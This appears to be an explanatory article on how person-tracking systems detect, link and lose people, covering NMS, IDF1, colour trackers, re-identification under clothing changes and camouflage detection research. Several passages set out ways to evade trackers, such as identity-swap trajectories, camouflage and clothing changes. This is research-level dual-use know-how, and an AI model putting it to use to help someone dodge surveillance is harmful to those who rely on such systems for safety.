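# Fooling machines that track people: camouflage, visual clutter and body contact

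## How a machine finds and follows a person

Person tracking is the computer vision task of finding people in video and telling them apart as they move. Surveillance cameras, driverless cars and drones use it. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) defines the wider task, multi-object tracking, as detecting every object of a given category in a video and giving each its own number, without knowing beforehand what the objects look like or where they are. Such a system can fail at several points, because the scene is difficult or because someone is trying to fool it.

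In November 2005, the roboticist Daniel H. Wilson published *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, a humorous paperback of advice for people facing a robot rebellion, including how to fool machines that track them. It covers, among other things, how to escape a murderous "smart" house and how to evade a swarm of robotic flies. Wilson had just finished a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, and a university news article quotes him as saying, "For every robotic sensor there's a weakness" (Gerson, 2005). He said the information was real but that he meant it as fun. Wilson told Mirsky (2006), in *Rampaging Robots and Killer Komodos*, that his own research concerned homes that watch over elderly people with pressure mats, contact switches and motion detectors, so cameras that follow people were not his specialty.

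Some of the advice concerns being seen and followed. *Man against the machine* (Brady, 2005) quotes the tips "Escape at right angles" and "Lose the human heat signature". *How to survive a robot uprising* (Cooke, 2006), an internet forum post, copies part of a New York Times article by Cornelia Dean, which advises drivers pursued by an unmanned vehicle to go in circles because this makes the car harder to track. *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* (2006), a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, has a similar list from an unnamed person who was reading about the subject. It recommends complex surroundings such as waterfalls and street traffic, mud and leaves to mask body heat, and rocks in the shoes to alter one's stride.

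Neither the reviews nor the post reports a test of these tips, but they are a reasonable guess at a tracking system's weak points. The tip about body heat targets the sensor, the one about busy surroundings targets the detection of people, and the one about sharp turns targets the prediction of where they will go next.

### From an image to a set of boxes

Suppose a camera over a station concourse records 30 frames a second, and the software behind it is already following a man as number 7 and a woman as number 12. Each new frame goes first to the detector, a model that finds people in a single image. The detector draws an upright rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person it finds. It also gives each box a confidence score from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that the box is more likely to hold a person. The raw output can include duplicates and false detections. There may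 be five boxes around the woman, each a few pixels off from the others, and one scoring 0.15 around a coat on a luggage trolley.

A confidence threshold removes the weak boxes. A low threshold lets the coat through, while a high one drops real people who stand half behind a pillar. *Beyond the Survey* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran five trackers on videos of dancers, varied only this threshold, and found the best balance between about 0.5 and 0.7. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that many boxes below the threshold contain partly hidden people, and built a tracker that compares these boxes with the people it is already following. A box scoring 0.3 where the woman should be is probably the woman. A box with the same score on the trolley matches nobody, so the tracker drops it. Lowering a person's score therefore doesn't necessarily hide them from such a tracker.

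That leaves the duplicates, and removing them takes a measure of how far two boxes coincide. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. For example, suppose two boxes are each 50 pixels wide and 100 high, level with each other and offset horizontally by 10 pixels. They share 40 × 100 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000. Their IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67.

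Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this number to delete boxes, on the assumption that a box which heavily overlaps a higher-scoring one is a duplicate of it:

1. Keep the box with the highest confidence score.
2. Compute its IoU with every other box still in play.
3. Delete each box whose IoU exceeds a set limit.
4. Repeat with the boxes that remain, until every box is either kept or gone.

*Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) lists limits from 0.3 to 0.8 in published trackers. BoT-SORT, with a limit of 0.65, would delete the weaker box of the pair in the example, while ByteTrack, at 0.70, would keep both. Keeping both adds a person who isn't there if the boxes are duplicates, but deleting one loses a real person if they show two people embracing. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, a limit of 0.8 did slightly better than 0.7. They attribute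 this to more effective removal of duplicates, but a higher limit removes fewer boxes, so the improvement more likely comes from keeping more real people who stand close together.

### From boxes to tracks

If detection has worked, the frame now has one box per person, but the boxes have no identity numbers. Most current systems use tracking by detection, which means they find people anew in each frame and then link the boxes into tracks. A track is the chain of boxes that the system assigns to one person under one identity number. Motion prediction estimates where each track will be in the new frame, usually by assuming that the person keeps the same speed and direction, and the box nearest to that position can then be added to the track. Appearance matching compares a numerical summary of each box's contents with the summaries stored for each track. This helps a person keep the same number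 through a gap in detection or a crossing with another person, where position alone would mislead. The program then pairs boxes with tracks to minimize the total mismatch.

Some boxes and tracks usually remain unmatched. A strong box that fits no track starts a provisional one, which the system confirms only after detections in several consecutive frames, so that a single false box is not counted as a person. A track with no matching box is marked as lost. The program keeps predicting its position for a while in case the person reappears, then deletes it. Yang and colleagues got their best results by confirming tracks after two frames and deleting lost ones after one second.

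A surveillance system may use the finished tracks to raise an alert or start recording. A driverless car uses them to predict each pedestrian's path, then plans its own movement around the prediction.

Ma and colleagues tried eight trackers with eight detectors and found that the choice of detector mattered far more than the choice of tracker. Better detection gave gains of more than 10%, compared with less than 5% for better linking. SORT, a 2016 tracker that uses only position, performed about as well as many much newer trackers when they all used the same boxes.

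End-to-end trackers learn detection and linking together in one network, although Ma and colleagues argue that these still locate people and then connect them over time. With a single-target tracker, an operator or another program marks one object in a starting frame, and the model follows it by comparing each new frame with a stored picture of the object (in older versions, little more than a record of its colours). The tracker keeps no list of the other people in view, so it can switch to a lookalike without recording that there were two candidates. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) points out that most surveillance and driving systems follow many objects at once. It is therefore unclear how much attacks on single-target trackers matter in practice.

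### Four failures and three causes

Back on the concourse, the woman walks past the man, behind a pillar and out towards the exit. The detector may miss her, producing no box although she is in full view. It may report a false person by putting a strong box on the coat or on a life-size figure in an advertisement. If the detector finds her again too late or too far from the predicted position, her track may be lost, and she continues as number 15 with nothing to connect 15 to 12. She and the man may also swap identities as they pass, so that he leaves as number 12 and she leaves as number 7.

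Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) observe in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that a missed detection can suppress an alarm, while a tracking error can produce a false trajectory that persists for a long time. A swap is also the hardest of the four to notice, because the output still shows two people, two high-confidence boxes and two unbroken tracks.

Ordinary conditions such as poor light, a crowd or a moving camera can cause any of these failures. On one video with heavy camera movement, Ma and colleagues cut identity errors from 223 to 92 just by correcting the predictions for the camera's motion. Unfamiliar footage is another everyday cause. In the same experiments, a newer detector that had not been trained on the benchmark's kind of scene found far fewer people than an older one that had.

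People can deliberately conceal themselves with mud, blankets, masks or stones in their shoes. These hide the person or change how they look or walk, and would work in much the same way on a human guard. An adversarial pattern, by contrast, is an image computed to make a model err, and a human observer may easily notice the person wearing it.

An attacker can also fool a tracker by moving in certain ways. Wang and colleagues computed walking and driving paths that make the tracker assign the attacker's identity number to somebody nearby. In simulation, these paths worked every time against SORT, whose workings the attacker knew (a white-box attack), and up to 93% of the time against five other trackers whose workings the attacker did not know (black-box). Researchers call this success on unfamiliar models "transfer". Simpler manoeuvres that a person can perform succeeded in up to 45% of real-world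 trials. In these, the attacker speeds up or slows down close to the target, which makes the tracker's straight-line forecast wrong. Wilson's right angles and circles are a cruder version of this tactic.

A detector's miss rate on ordinary street video does not predict how well it will detect people using a pattern computed to fool it. Likewise, a pattern's success against one model is weak evidence about how often detectors miss people in dark coats.

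### Counting the failures

The miss rate is the share of people present for whom the detector produces no adequate box. "Adequate" usually means an IoU of at least 0.5 with a box that a human annotator drew. The attack success rate is the share of trials or frames in which the intended error occurs, but studies define success differently. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier studies of attacks on tracking counted a success whenever the target received a new number. Wang and colleagues require that the target take over the attacker's old number, so percentages under the two rules are not comparable.

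An identity switch is an error in which a person's track number changes or passes to someone else, so the count includes both the woman who becomes number 15 and the pair who trade numbers. It takes no account of how long the damage lasts. IDF1 does. It matches whole tracks one to one with real people, in the way that gives the most correct frames, and then computes

IDF1 = 2C / (2C + F + M)

where C is the number of boxes with the right identity, F the number of boxes the system produced that have no correct match, and M the number of true positions left without one. Suppose the woman is in view for 100 frames and the detector finds her in all of them, but her number changes after frame 60. The best match credits the system with 60 frames, F and M are both 40, and IDF1 is 120/200, or 0.60. Had the number changed after frame 95, it would be 0.95. Both cases have exactly one identity switch.

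A third common score, MOTA, starts at 100% and subtracts for misses, false boxes and identity switches. It would be 99% in either case. On DanceTrack, a benchmark of dancers who look alike and move unpredictably, Yang and colleagues' tracker reached a MOTA of 92% but an IDF1 of 66%, because it found nearly everybody but often confused them with one another. Its IDF1 there was 24% using appearance alone and 62% using position alone. On ordinary street scenes, those two settings scored within one point of each other.

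### One frame and many

Many studies of adversarial patterns report success frame by frame. Dela Cruz and colleagues caution that suppressing a detector in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers the identity over time, which the waiting period for lost tracks allows it to do. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found an attack must make an object vanish at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to influence a tracker, and they add that no attack on a detector had yet done so. The exact figure must depend on how long the tracker keeps a lost track.

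If every frame were an independent trial, a pattern that hid its wearer in 90% of frames would hide them for 60 frames in a row only about twice in a thousand attempts. The wearer's real odds are better, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and failures come in runs. Preventing a track from starting is also much easier than breaking one. With the same pattern, and again treating frames as independent, a tracker that needs three consecutive detections to confirm a person would get them within 60 frames only about one time in twenty. A tracker that needs two would get them about two times in five.

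Scattered misses do lower a tracker's scores. Ma and colleagues deleted a fifth of the true boxes in a set of crowd videos, shifted the rest slightly and added false boxes, and the scores of most of the eight trackers they tested fell sharply. This is compatible with the 98% figure, because each missing box lowers the score whether or not a person's track breaks.

An attack that swaps identities has to work for much less time. The one by Wang and colleagues leaves the detector working correctly throughout and confuses the tracker during the brief period when two people are close together. If it succeeds, the wrong person keeps the identity number afterwards.

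## Tracking by skin and clothing colour

Early trackers often followed a patch of colour instead of using a person detector. This took little computing power, and the colour stayed much the same when a person turned or bent over. *Computer Vision Face Tracking For Use in a Perceptual User Interface* (Gary Bradski, 1998) described a face tracker called CAMSHIFT (Continuously Adaptive Mean Shift). Bradski, who worked at Intel, wanted people to control a computer by moving their heads, so the tracker had to leave most of the processor free for other programs. It processed 30 small frames a second on a 300 MHz Pentium II, and more than 30 people used it in demonstrations to play games such as Quake 2 without their hands.

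### CAMSHIFT and the colour of skin

CAMSHIFT splits the colour of each pixel into hue, saturation and brightness. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, such as red, yellow or blue, and saturation is the strength of the colour. The tracker's model of a face is a histogram of hue alone, which means a count of how often each hue occurs. It works in five steps:

1. Ask the user to centre their face in a box on the screen, and build the histogram from the skin inside the box.
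2. Look up the hue of each pixel in a new frame, and replace the pixel with a number from 0 to 255 for how common that hue is in the histogram. This gives a probability image, in which skin is bright and most other things are dark.
3. Place a search window where the face was in the previous frame, and find the centre of mass of the brightness inside it. If I is a pixel's value, the horizontal centre is Σ(x·I) / ΣI and the vertical centre is Σ(y·I) / ΣI.
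4. Move the window to that centre, and repeat step 3 until the window barely moves.
5. Set the window's width to 2√(ΣI / 256) and its height to 1.2 times the width, then start on the next frame from there.

When the person moves right, more of the skin lies in the right half of the old window, so the centre of mass shifts right and the window follows. When the person leans towards the camera, the face fills more pixels, so ΣI grows and the window widens.

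Bradski left out saturation on purpose. He calls it a misconception that a tracker needs different colour models for black and white people. "Except for albinos, humans are all the same color (hue)," he writes, and darker skin merely has greater saturation. The paper gives no measurements to support this. GNOME's *CamTrack Visual Face Tracking*, the project page of a similar tracker for a free computer desktop, makes the same argument but admits that it works less well in practice. Cameras and image formats distort colour, the measured hue is not fully independent of saturation, and skin that registers as almost black has no usable hue at all. The developer also reports that the program easily tracked a colleague with dark Indian skin after learning only from the developer's own very pale face. That is one person, but it suggests that the trouble comes mostly from dark pixels, and so from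 skin and lighting together. (Modern detectors do not look up hues in a table, so differences in how well they detect people by skin tone need another explanation.)

Hue is unreliable in dark pixels because a small change in their colour values can change it greatly. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 3, 2 and 2 has a pure red hue. Raising the green value by one, which gives 3, 3 and 2, shifts the hue by 60 degrees to yellow. The same step in a well-lit pixel, from 200, 150 and 130 to 200, 151 and 130, shifts it by less than one degree. CAMSHIFT therefore ignores very dark pixels. It also ignores very bright ones, because in sunlight white objects can take on the hue of skin. Bradski says this lets the tracker tolerate a wide range of lighting, but that it cannot work in a very dim scene unless the camera compensates, and that coloured light causes errors.

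Bradski's claims about distractors rest on small tests. In five runs with another face moving in the background, the tracked position was off by about half a pixel on average and never by more than two. In five more runs, a hand passed in front of the face, and the average disturbance was below three pixels. The background face rarely entered the search window, so the first test is weak evidence of how the tracker handles two faces that touch or cross. Bradski also makes an exception for faces and hands that cover much of the original face.

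### Comparing whole sets of colours

A face tracker is of little use when the person's back is turned. In *Real-Time Tracking of Non-Rigid Objects using Mean Shift*, Comaniciu, Ramesh and Meer (2000) used the same kind of moving window to follow whole people by all their colours, mostly those of their clothes. Someone first draws an ellipse around the target. The program then records what share of the ellipse each colour fills, giving less weight to pixels near the edge, which often show background. Their fuller 2003 account, *Kernel-Based Object Tracking*, divides red, green and blue into 16 levels each, which makes 4,096 possible colours.

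To compare a region of a new frame with the target, the tracker uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

ρ = Σ √(p·q)

Here q is the share of one colour in the stored target, p is its share in the new region, and the sum runs over all colours. The result is 1 if the target and the region have the same share of every colour, and 0 if they have no colour in common.

For example, suppose the target is 0.7 red (a shirt), 0.2 blue and 0.1 grey. The person walks into the shade, and some of the red now registers as grey, so the shares become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The score is

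√(0.5 × 0.7) + √(0.2 × 0.2) + √(0.3 × 0.1) = 0.5916 + 0.2000 + 0.1732, or about 0.965.

A stranger in the same red shirt stands nearby in full light, with shares of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The stranger's score is

√(0.7 × 0.7) + √(0.1 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.1) = 0.7000 + 0.1414 + 0.1414, or about 0.983.

The stranger is the better match, so the tracker settles on the stranger if both people are within its reach.

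That reach is short, because the tracker does not search the whole frame. It starts from the last known position and gives each pixel the weight √(q/p), where p is now the share of that pixel's colour in the window. The weight is above 1 for colours the window has too little of and below 1 for colours it has too much of. The window moves to the weighted average position of its pixels and repeats this until it stops moving, which took about four moves per frame on a video of an American football player. By contrast, CAMSHIFT weights a pixel only by how common its hue is in the model, however much of that hue the window already holds. Comaniciu and colleagues argue that this can bias the position considerably.

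The tracker may therefore switch to a stranger who passes within about a body's width of the target, but a stranger across the street won't affect it. In the football video, nearby players in similar colours made the similarity scores around the tracked player lopsided, but the tracker still found him.

The score gives little warning of such a mistake. In a two-minute video of a woman on a subway platform, Comaniciu and colleagues plotted the distance √(1 − ρ) for every frame. Even while the tracker followed her correctly, the distance stayed near 0.3 because video compression had degraded the colours. It rose to about 0.6 when somebody partly hid her. These distances correspond to scores of 0.91 and 0.64. Both people in the red-shirt example score well above 0.91, so an alarm triggered by low scores would not go off when the tracker switched between them.

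### Where colour fails

Covering the skin hides the colour that CAMSHIFT follows. The window's width is proportional to the square root of the total brightness, so a scarf that hides three quarters of the visible skin halves the width. If no skin remains visible, the total is zero and there is no centre of mass. A bare hand over the face adds skin, and the window includes the hand for a while. Putting a coat on over the red shirt likewise hides the colour that the mean-shift tracker follows.

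CAMSHIFT's window grows to cover the whole connected skin-coloured region, so if the wall behind a face has the same hue, the window spreads across both. GNOME advises against sitting in front of a "beige wall with a pink uplight". A change to coloured light can also make the stored histogram wrong, because the histogram records the face's colours under the earlier light. When light comes from one side, the tracker locks onto either the lit or the shadowed part of the face, according to GNOME.

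Clothing that matches the background hides a person from a colour tracker. If a person in grey walks along a grey wall, every position of the tracking window scores about the same, so the window can stay behind while the person walks out of it. A histogram also does not record where the colours are. A red shirt above blue trousers gives the same histogram as a blue shirt above red trousers, if the two garments cover equal areas at equal distances from the window's centre.

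Comaniciu and colleagues tried to reduce the background's influence by measuring the colours around the target and giving the common ones less weight. Each colour's weight is the smallest nonzero share of any colour in the surroundings, divided by the colour's own share there. If the surroundings in the red-shirt example are 0.6 grey, 0.3 blue and 0.1 red, red keeps its full weight, blue drops to a third and grey to a sixth. The shaded person's score rises from 0.965 to 0.989, because the grey of the shadow now matters less. But the stranger's score also rises, from 0.983 to 0.995, and is still higher. The method helps distinguish the target from a wall, but it can't help distinguish the target from a lookalike with the same distinctive colour. It also does little for a target wearing grey against a grey background, who has no distinctive colour to emphasise.

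The obvious way to handle changing light is to update the model, and Comaniciu and colleagues assume that another part of the system does this from time to time. If each frame's update blends 5% of the window's current colours into the model, and the window has moved onto the stranger, the original person's share of the model after n frames is 0.95ⁿ. That is 49% after 14 frames and less than 5% after 60, which is two seconds of video. By then the stranger scores almost 1, while the original person scores only about 0.983 even back in full light. The model now describes the wrong person, and the tracker cannot detect the error from its own records. Slower updates postpone this, but they leave the model out of date when the target walks into the shade.

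Another remedy is to predict the target's motion. With a Kalman filter, a standard prediction method, the mean-shift tracker followed a hand while another hand hid it completely. Prediction helps less when a person stops or turns back behind a pillar. Comaniciu and colleagues caution against applying their tracker "blindly" and advise users to check that the chosen colours distinguish the target.

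### From histograms to learned features

Neural networks have since replaced the colour histogram in most work on recognising people by appearance. Many trackers use a re-identification network, which recognises the same person across time or cameras by overall appearance. The network converts each picture into a numerical summary, called its features, and the smaller the distance between the features of two pictures, the better the match. Modern single-target trackers also rely on learned features, but they can still switch to a lookalike.

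Training decides what the features contain. A common method takes one picture, a second picture of the same person and a picture of somebody else, and computes

loss = max(0, d_same − d_other + m)

where d_same and d_other are the distances from the first picture to the other two, and m is a margin. If the distances are 0.9 and 1.0 and the margin is 0.3, the loss is 0.2, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The formula doesn't mention faces, body shape or clothes. It rewards anything that separates the people in the training pictures, and when everybody wears one outfit throughout, clothing does that very well.

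Psalta, Tsironis and Karantzalos (2025), in *What really matters for person re-identification?*, tested which attributes help a network recognise people. They gave the network true labels for attributes such as age, hair length, bags and clothing colour, and switched the labels on and off. On two older benchmarks, the colour of the trousers or skirt had the largest estimated effect. It raised mean average precision by about 2 points on Market-1501 and 0.6 on DukeMTMC. This score, out of 100, reflects how near the top of the results all the pictures of the right person appear. Hats made no measurable difference, perhaps because few people wore them. The experiment shows which extra information helps a network, which is only indirect evidence of what ordinary networks rely on without the labels.

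*Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) gives more direct evidence that a model can identify many people by clothing alone, even if it wasn't built to do so. The paper tested an image-search model trained on subjects other than people. When the test pictures showed only people's upper clothing, the model still found the same person with a mean average precision of 25.6%.

Models that use learned features can also make the mistake in the red-shirt example. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) describes a conventional model that, after a severe change in lighting, matched a person to the dark silhouette of someone else on a bicycle.

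### When people change clothes

Clothes-changing benchmarks test how much a system depends on clothing. The system receives a picture of a person and ranks a gallery of other pictures by their similarity to it. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. That person wears the same clothes in the gallery in one version of the test and different clothes in another.

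*Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a single model with and without a change of clothes on three benchmarks. PRCC has 221 people with two outfits each, LTCC has 152 people with 2 to 14 outfits each, and VC-Clothes has 512 characters from a video game. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) used CHIRLA, a set of office recordings made over seven months that none of the tested models had trained on. The paper compared searches within one session with searches across days, when the participants had changed clothes.

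| Benchmark | Source | Rank-1, same clothes | Rank-1, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | Xiao and colleagues | 100% | 68.0% |
| LTCC | Xiao and colleagues | 89.2% | 53.6% |
| VC-Clothes | Xiao and colleagues | 95.7% | 89.8% |
| CHIRLA, best specialist model | Dominguez-Dager and colleagues | 65.5% | 35.5% |

On the three benchmarks with real people, scores fell by 30 to 36 points when people changed clothes. *Evolution of ReID* (2025), a survey, reports a similar fall, from almost 99–100% to around 64–66%. The loss on VC-Clothes was small, probably because it shows video-game characters rather than real people. Clothing may not explain the whole fall in the other tests. On PRCC, the pictures with changed clothes come from a different camera than those with the same clothes, and on CHIRLA, the searches across days differ in more than clothing. CHIRLA also has only 22 people.

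These figures don't directly show how often a tracker fails. A tracker usually chooses among the few people near the predicted position, which is easier than searching a large gallery. People seldom change clothes within one shot, so clothing is a sensible cue over a few seconds, except in a group dressed alike. The benchmark results matter more when a person leaves one camera's view and appears in another's, or comes back the next day. The detector still finds a person in new clothes, but the system treats them as somebody new or gives them somebody else's identity.

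### Do newer models depend less on clothing?

Scores with changed clothes have improved considerably. Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, list a 2022 method that reached 55.2% on PRCC and 40.1% on LTCC, and their own best results are 74.5% and 60.9%. MINER trains a network on batches that contain different people who look alike, together with pictures of each person in outfits that look as different as possible. A network that relies on clothes does badly on such a batch, so training pushes it towards other cues. The method needs a label for every outfit and at least two outfits per person.

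Models may still rely on clothing despite the improvement. In some of PRCC's pairs only the top changes, so a model can get some changed-clothes searches right by matching the trousers. For one such person, Xiao and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture their model responded to when it was given no information about whether the clothes had changed. The response was strongest on the trousers.

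Ignoring clothes can also make a model less accurate when people haven't changed them. Xiao and colleagues ran two earlier models on LTCC. The one built for changed clothes scored 44.6% with changed clothes and 79.9% with the same ones, while CLIP-ReID, which makes no allowance for changes, scored 36.2% and 84.7%. Xiao and colleagues' own model is given an instruction about whether to expect changed clothes. On PRCC, wrongly instructing it that the clothes had not changed lowered its accuracy from 67.0% to 61.4%. An operator looking for a suspect often can't know which instruction is right, so the model also has a neutral setting. Nir and colleagues found no such trade-off. On LTCC's general test, where the gallery mixes old and new outfits, MINER reached 93.8%, against 85.0% for the best earlier method they list. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how a model learns.

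Results are safer to compare within a single paper than between papers. For CLIP-ReID on PRCC with changed clothes, Xiao and colleagues report 61.5% and Nir and colleagues report 17.5%. This 44-point gap is larger than all the progress since 2022. Nir and colleagues say their figure is low because the model was not trained for changed clothes, which suggests that the two groups prepared it differently.

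Dominguez-Dager and colleagues added a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, to two specialist models. Whenever the specialist models disagreed about the best match, the vision-language model received the picture of the person along with up to 16 candidates and ranked the candidates. Rank-1 accuracy rose from 65.5% to 77.4% within a session and from 35.5% to 46.9% across days, but the gap between the two conditions remained about 30 points. In one case, the vision-language model treated long hair as a sign that a person was a woman and moved the correct pictures down the list.

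## Hiding, disguise and unfamiliar appearance

A person who changes clothes may lose their identity number, but the detector still finds them. In other cases the detector draws no box around a person in front of the camera, even though no computed pattern is involved. The person may contrast too little with the background, show too little of their body, or have a shape or way of moving that was missing from the training pictures.

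A learned detector processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to small differences in brightness and colour, such as the edge of a sleeve, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as an arm or a head above shoulders. Camouflage weakens the edges by reducing contrast, so more light or a closer camera helps. A pillar leaves the visible edges sharp but hides part of the body, so another camera angle helps. A somersaulting person has sharp edges and a fully visible body, but the training pictures may never have contained a body in that arrangement, so new training pictures help.

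Poor contrast harms tracking most when the person is far away. Suppose a sleeve has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the bark behind it has 124, and camera noise shifts each pixel by about 5. Averaging 100 pixels on each side of the edge reduces the noise in the comparison to about 0.7, so the difference of 4 is easy to detect. If the person is so far away that only 4 pixels fall on each side, the noise is about 3.5 and can easily hide the edge.

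*SeamCam* (Karimi Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues, 2026) uses four pictures of animals to illustrate the difference between poor contrast and a hidden body. A detector found two partly hidden but conspicuous animals with high confidence, and gave low scores to two that were in full view but well camouflaged. These chosen examples show that a detector can do better on a partly hidden animal than on one in full view, but they can't establish how common either result is.

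High-contrast markings can also conceal some animals by breaking up their outline. A detector may then draw boxes around only pieces of the animal, or around patches of background with similar markings.

### Camouflaged people and human observers

Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, compared a detector with human observers. They pasted a picture of a man in a camouflage suit into photographs of Dutch scrubland and an Amsterdam street, at many positions, and made him smaller at more distant ones. They then ran YOLOv4-tiny, a small model from the YOLO family of fast detectors, on the images. They accepted any box that scored above 0.0001, so a man they counted as found could still score below the threshold of a working surveillance system.

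The man was detected with an average confidence score of 0.77 when the colours of his suit came from the other scene and 0.63 when they came from the scene he stood in. Matching colours made him harder to detect but rarely hid him. In the same suit, he was highly visible in some places and invisible in others because the background changed. This variation is a problem for anyone who relies on camouflage while moving, since a tracker may need only two or three good frames to start a track.

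Six people, two of whom wrote the paper, then searched for the man in 64 of the pictures. In the scrubland they took an average of 883 milliseconds to find him when his colours matched the scene and 671 when his colours did not. In the street the times were 935 and 860. Across all the pictures, the correlation between the detector's score and the search time was −0.65, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with a faster search. The observers also reported how far from the man they could look and still recognise him, and this distance had a correlation of 0.76 with the detector's score.

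Karimi Monsefi and colleagues found similar agreement for animals. They told a detector which species to look for and scored each picture's camouflage as 1 − D, where D is the highest IoU that any combination of the detected regions achieved with the animal's true outline. They also showed pairs of pictures to 94 people and asked which animal was better camouflaged. The score agreed with the majority in 78.8% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With three alternative detectors, agreement ranged from 77.5% to 79.7%. This suggests that when the difficulty is low contrast, people and different detectors tend to have trouble with the same pictures.

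People and the detector agree less about shape. One suit that Van der Burg and colleagues tested had a random pattern of blotches in the colours of the scrubland, with strong contrast between light and dark, and was not designed to defeat the detector. In the street, the detector's score for the man in this suit rose as he got farther away, whereas scores usually fell with distance. The researchers suggest that at close range the dark blotches made an arm or a leg seem to be missing, and that people need to see less of a body than the detector does to recognise it. Shading that brought out the limbs raised the scores for nearby figures in the other suits, which fits this explanation.

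They also filmed a real man in a Dutch woodland uniform and helmet as he walked through a forest for 59 seconds. The detector found him in the vast majority of the 950 frames. It gave him a lower score when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree, and missed him when he squatted. The six observers viewed 14 of the frames in which the detector had found him. On average, they needed only 500 to 750 milliseconds to spot him, although the detector's scores for those frames ranged from 0.26 to 0.97.

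The squat is limited evidence about unfamiliar shapes, because a squatting man is also shorter in the picture and his arms and legs may cover one another. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to compare standing and squatting figures of the same height in pixels, with the same amount of body showing. Van der Burg and colleagues note that newer versions of YOLO handle hidden and camouflaged people better.

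### Scores on camouflage benchmarks

Most research on detecting camouflage uses pictures of animals. According to *Camouflaged Object Detection with Feature Grafting and Distractor Aware* (2023), fewer than 10% of the 2,500 images in CAMO, a common dataset, show artificial camouflage such as uniforms or body paint, and the 10,000 images in COD10K show none. Hwang and Ma (2026) say in *Military camouflaged object detection with deep learning using dataset development and combination* that research on military camouflage is also scarce.

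*Toward Realistic Camouflaged Object Detection* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds bounding boxes and category names to three existing datasets to test ordinary detectors on them. The largest, COD10K-D, has 6,000 training pictures, 4,000 test pictures and 68 categories, mostly kinds of animal. *YCDa* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses COD10K-D to test small detectors that run in real time. Both papers report mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects, names them correctly and fits the boxes closely.

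| Detector, after training on COD10K-D | Source | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with a small image network (ResNet-50) | Xin and colleagues | 8.3 |
| YOLO12s | Zheng and colleagues | 8.5 |
| YOLOv8s | Zheng and colleagues | 11.2 |
| YOLO12s, adapted for camouflage | Zheng and colleagues | 18.0 |
| Faster R-CNN with a large image network (Swin-L) | Xin and colleagues | 32.1 |
| Grounding DINO | Xin and colleagues | 58.7 |
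| Grounding DINO, adapted for camouflage | Xin and colleagues | 60.6 |

Grounding DINO is a large detector, trained on many pictures paired with text, that searches for whatever a user names. It scored about seven times as high as the weakest models on the same test pictures. The images therefore contained much of the information needed to find and name these animals, but the weaker detectors failed to use it. The choice of model mattered far more than adapting it to camouflage, which added only about 2 points to Grounding DINO's score.

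A low mAP can reflect misnamed animals as well as missed ones. A detector that scored 8 may have boxed a katydid, a kind of bush cricket, and called it a grasshopper. When Xin and colleagues ignored the category and measured only the position of the boxes, the weakest Faster R-CNN scored 95.7%. That figure probably overstates how well it finds insects, because they warn that a model trained without categories can place a good box by learning the sharp edges of the plant in front of an insect. Still, a person detector doesn't have to identify species, so the mAP scores probably exaggerate how often an equally good detector would miss people.

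In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, newer versions of YOLO scored lower than older ones: 11.2 for YOLOv8s, 10.4 for YOLO11s and 8.5 for YOLO12s. They argue that the newer models rely too much on colour and so make mistakes when an animal matches its background. Their fix, YCDa, splits the image into brightness and colour and gives more weight to whichever is more informative. It raised the score of YOLO12s from 8.5 to 18.0 and slowed it by only about 5%.

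Their other results cast some doubt on the explanation about colour. Splitting the image alone gave 16.3 and the new weighting alone gave 16.6, so most of the gain did not depend on separating colour from brightness. The adapted models also had different preliminary training from the originals, which may account for part of the difference. On RT-DETR, a detector with a different design, YCDa raised the score on COD10K-D by about 1 point but lowered it on the other two datasets by about 2 and 7 points.

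Specialised models still make mistakes that a colour histogram would make. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) includes failures in which a striped object drew the prediction away from the target and a ghost pipefish merged with a rock of the same texture.

### Detectors trained on camouflaged people

Researchers have been building detectors for people in camouflage for some years. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Research on Camouflaged Human Target Detection Based on Deep Learning*, modified a YOLO model to give less weight to the surroundings. Pijarowski, Wolpert and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Grounded SAM for self-supervised frugal camouflaged human detection*, show more clearly how much training matters. They used CPD1K, a set of forest pictures that each contain exactly one camouflaged person, to test two models trained to find camouflaged animals. These models mark the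 pixels of the hidden object instead of drawing a box around it. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how well the marked pixels matched the person's true outline.

| Model | Trained on animals only | After 30 pictures of people | After all 480 pictures of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HitNet | 0.564 | 0.734 | 0.828 |
| SINet-V2 | 0.529 | 0.620 | 0.767 |

The test pictures had the same contrast each time, so low contrast alone cannot explain the poor scores of the animal-trained models. In one picture, HitNet missed the man and marked part of a tree, perhaps because that part looked like an animal sitting on bark. The extra training may also have taught the models what this dataset's forests look like, so the improvement could be smaller elsewhere.

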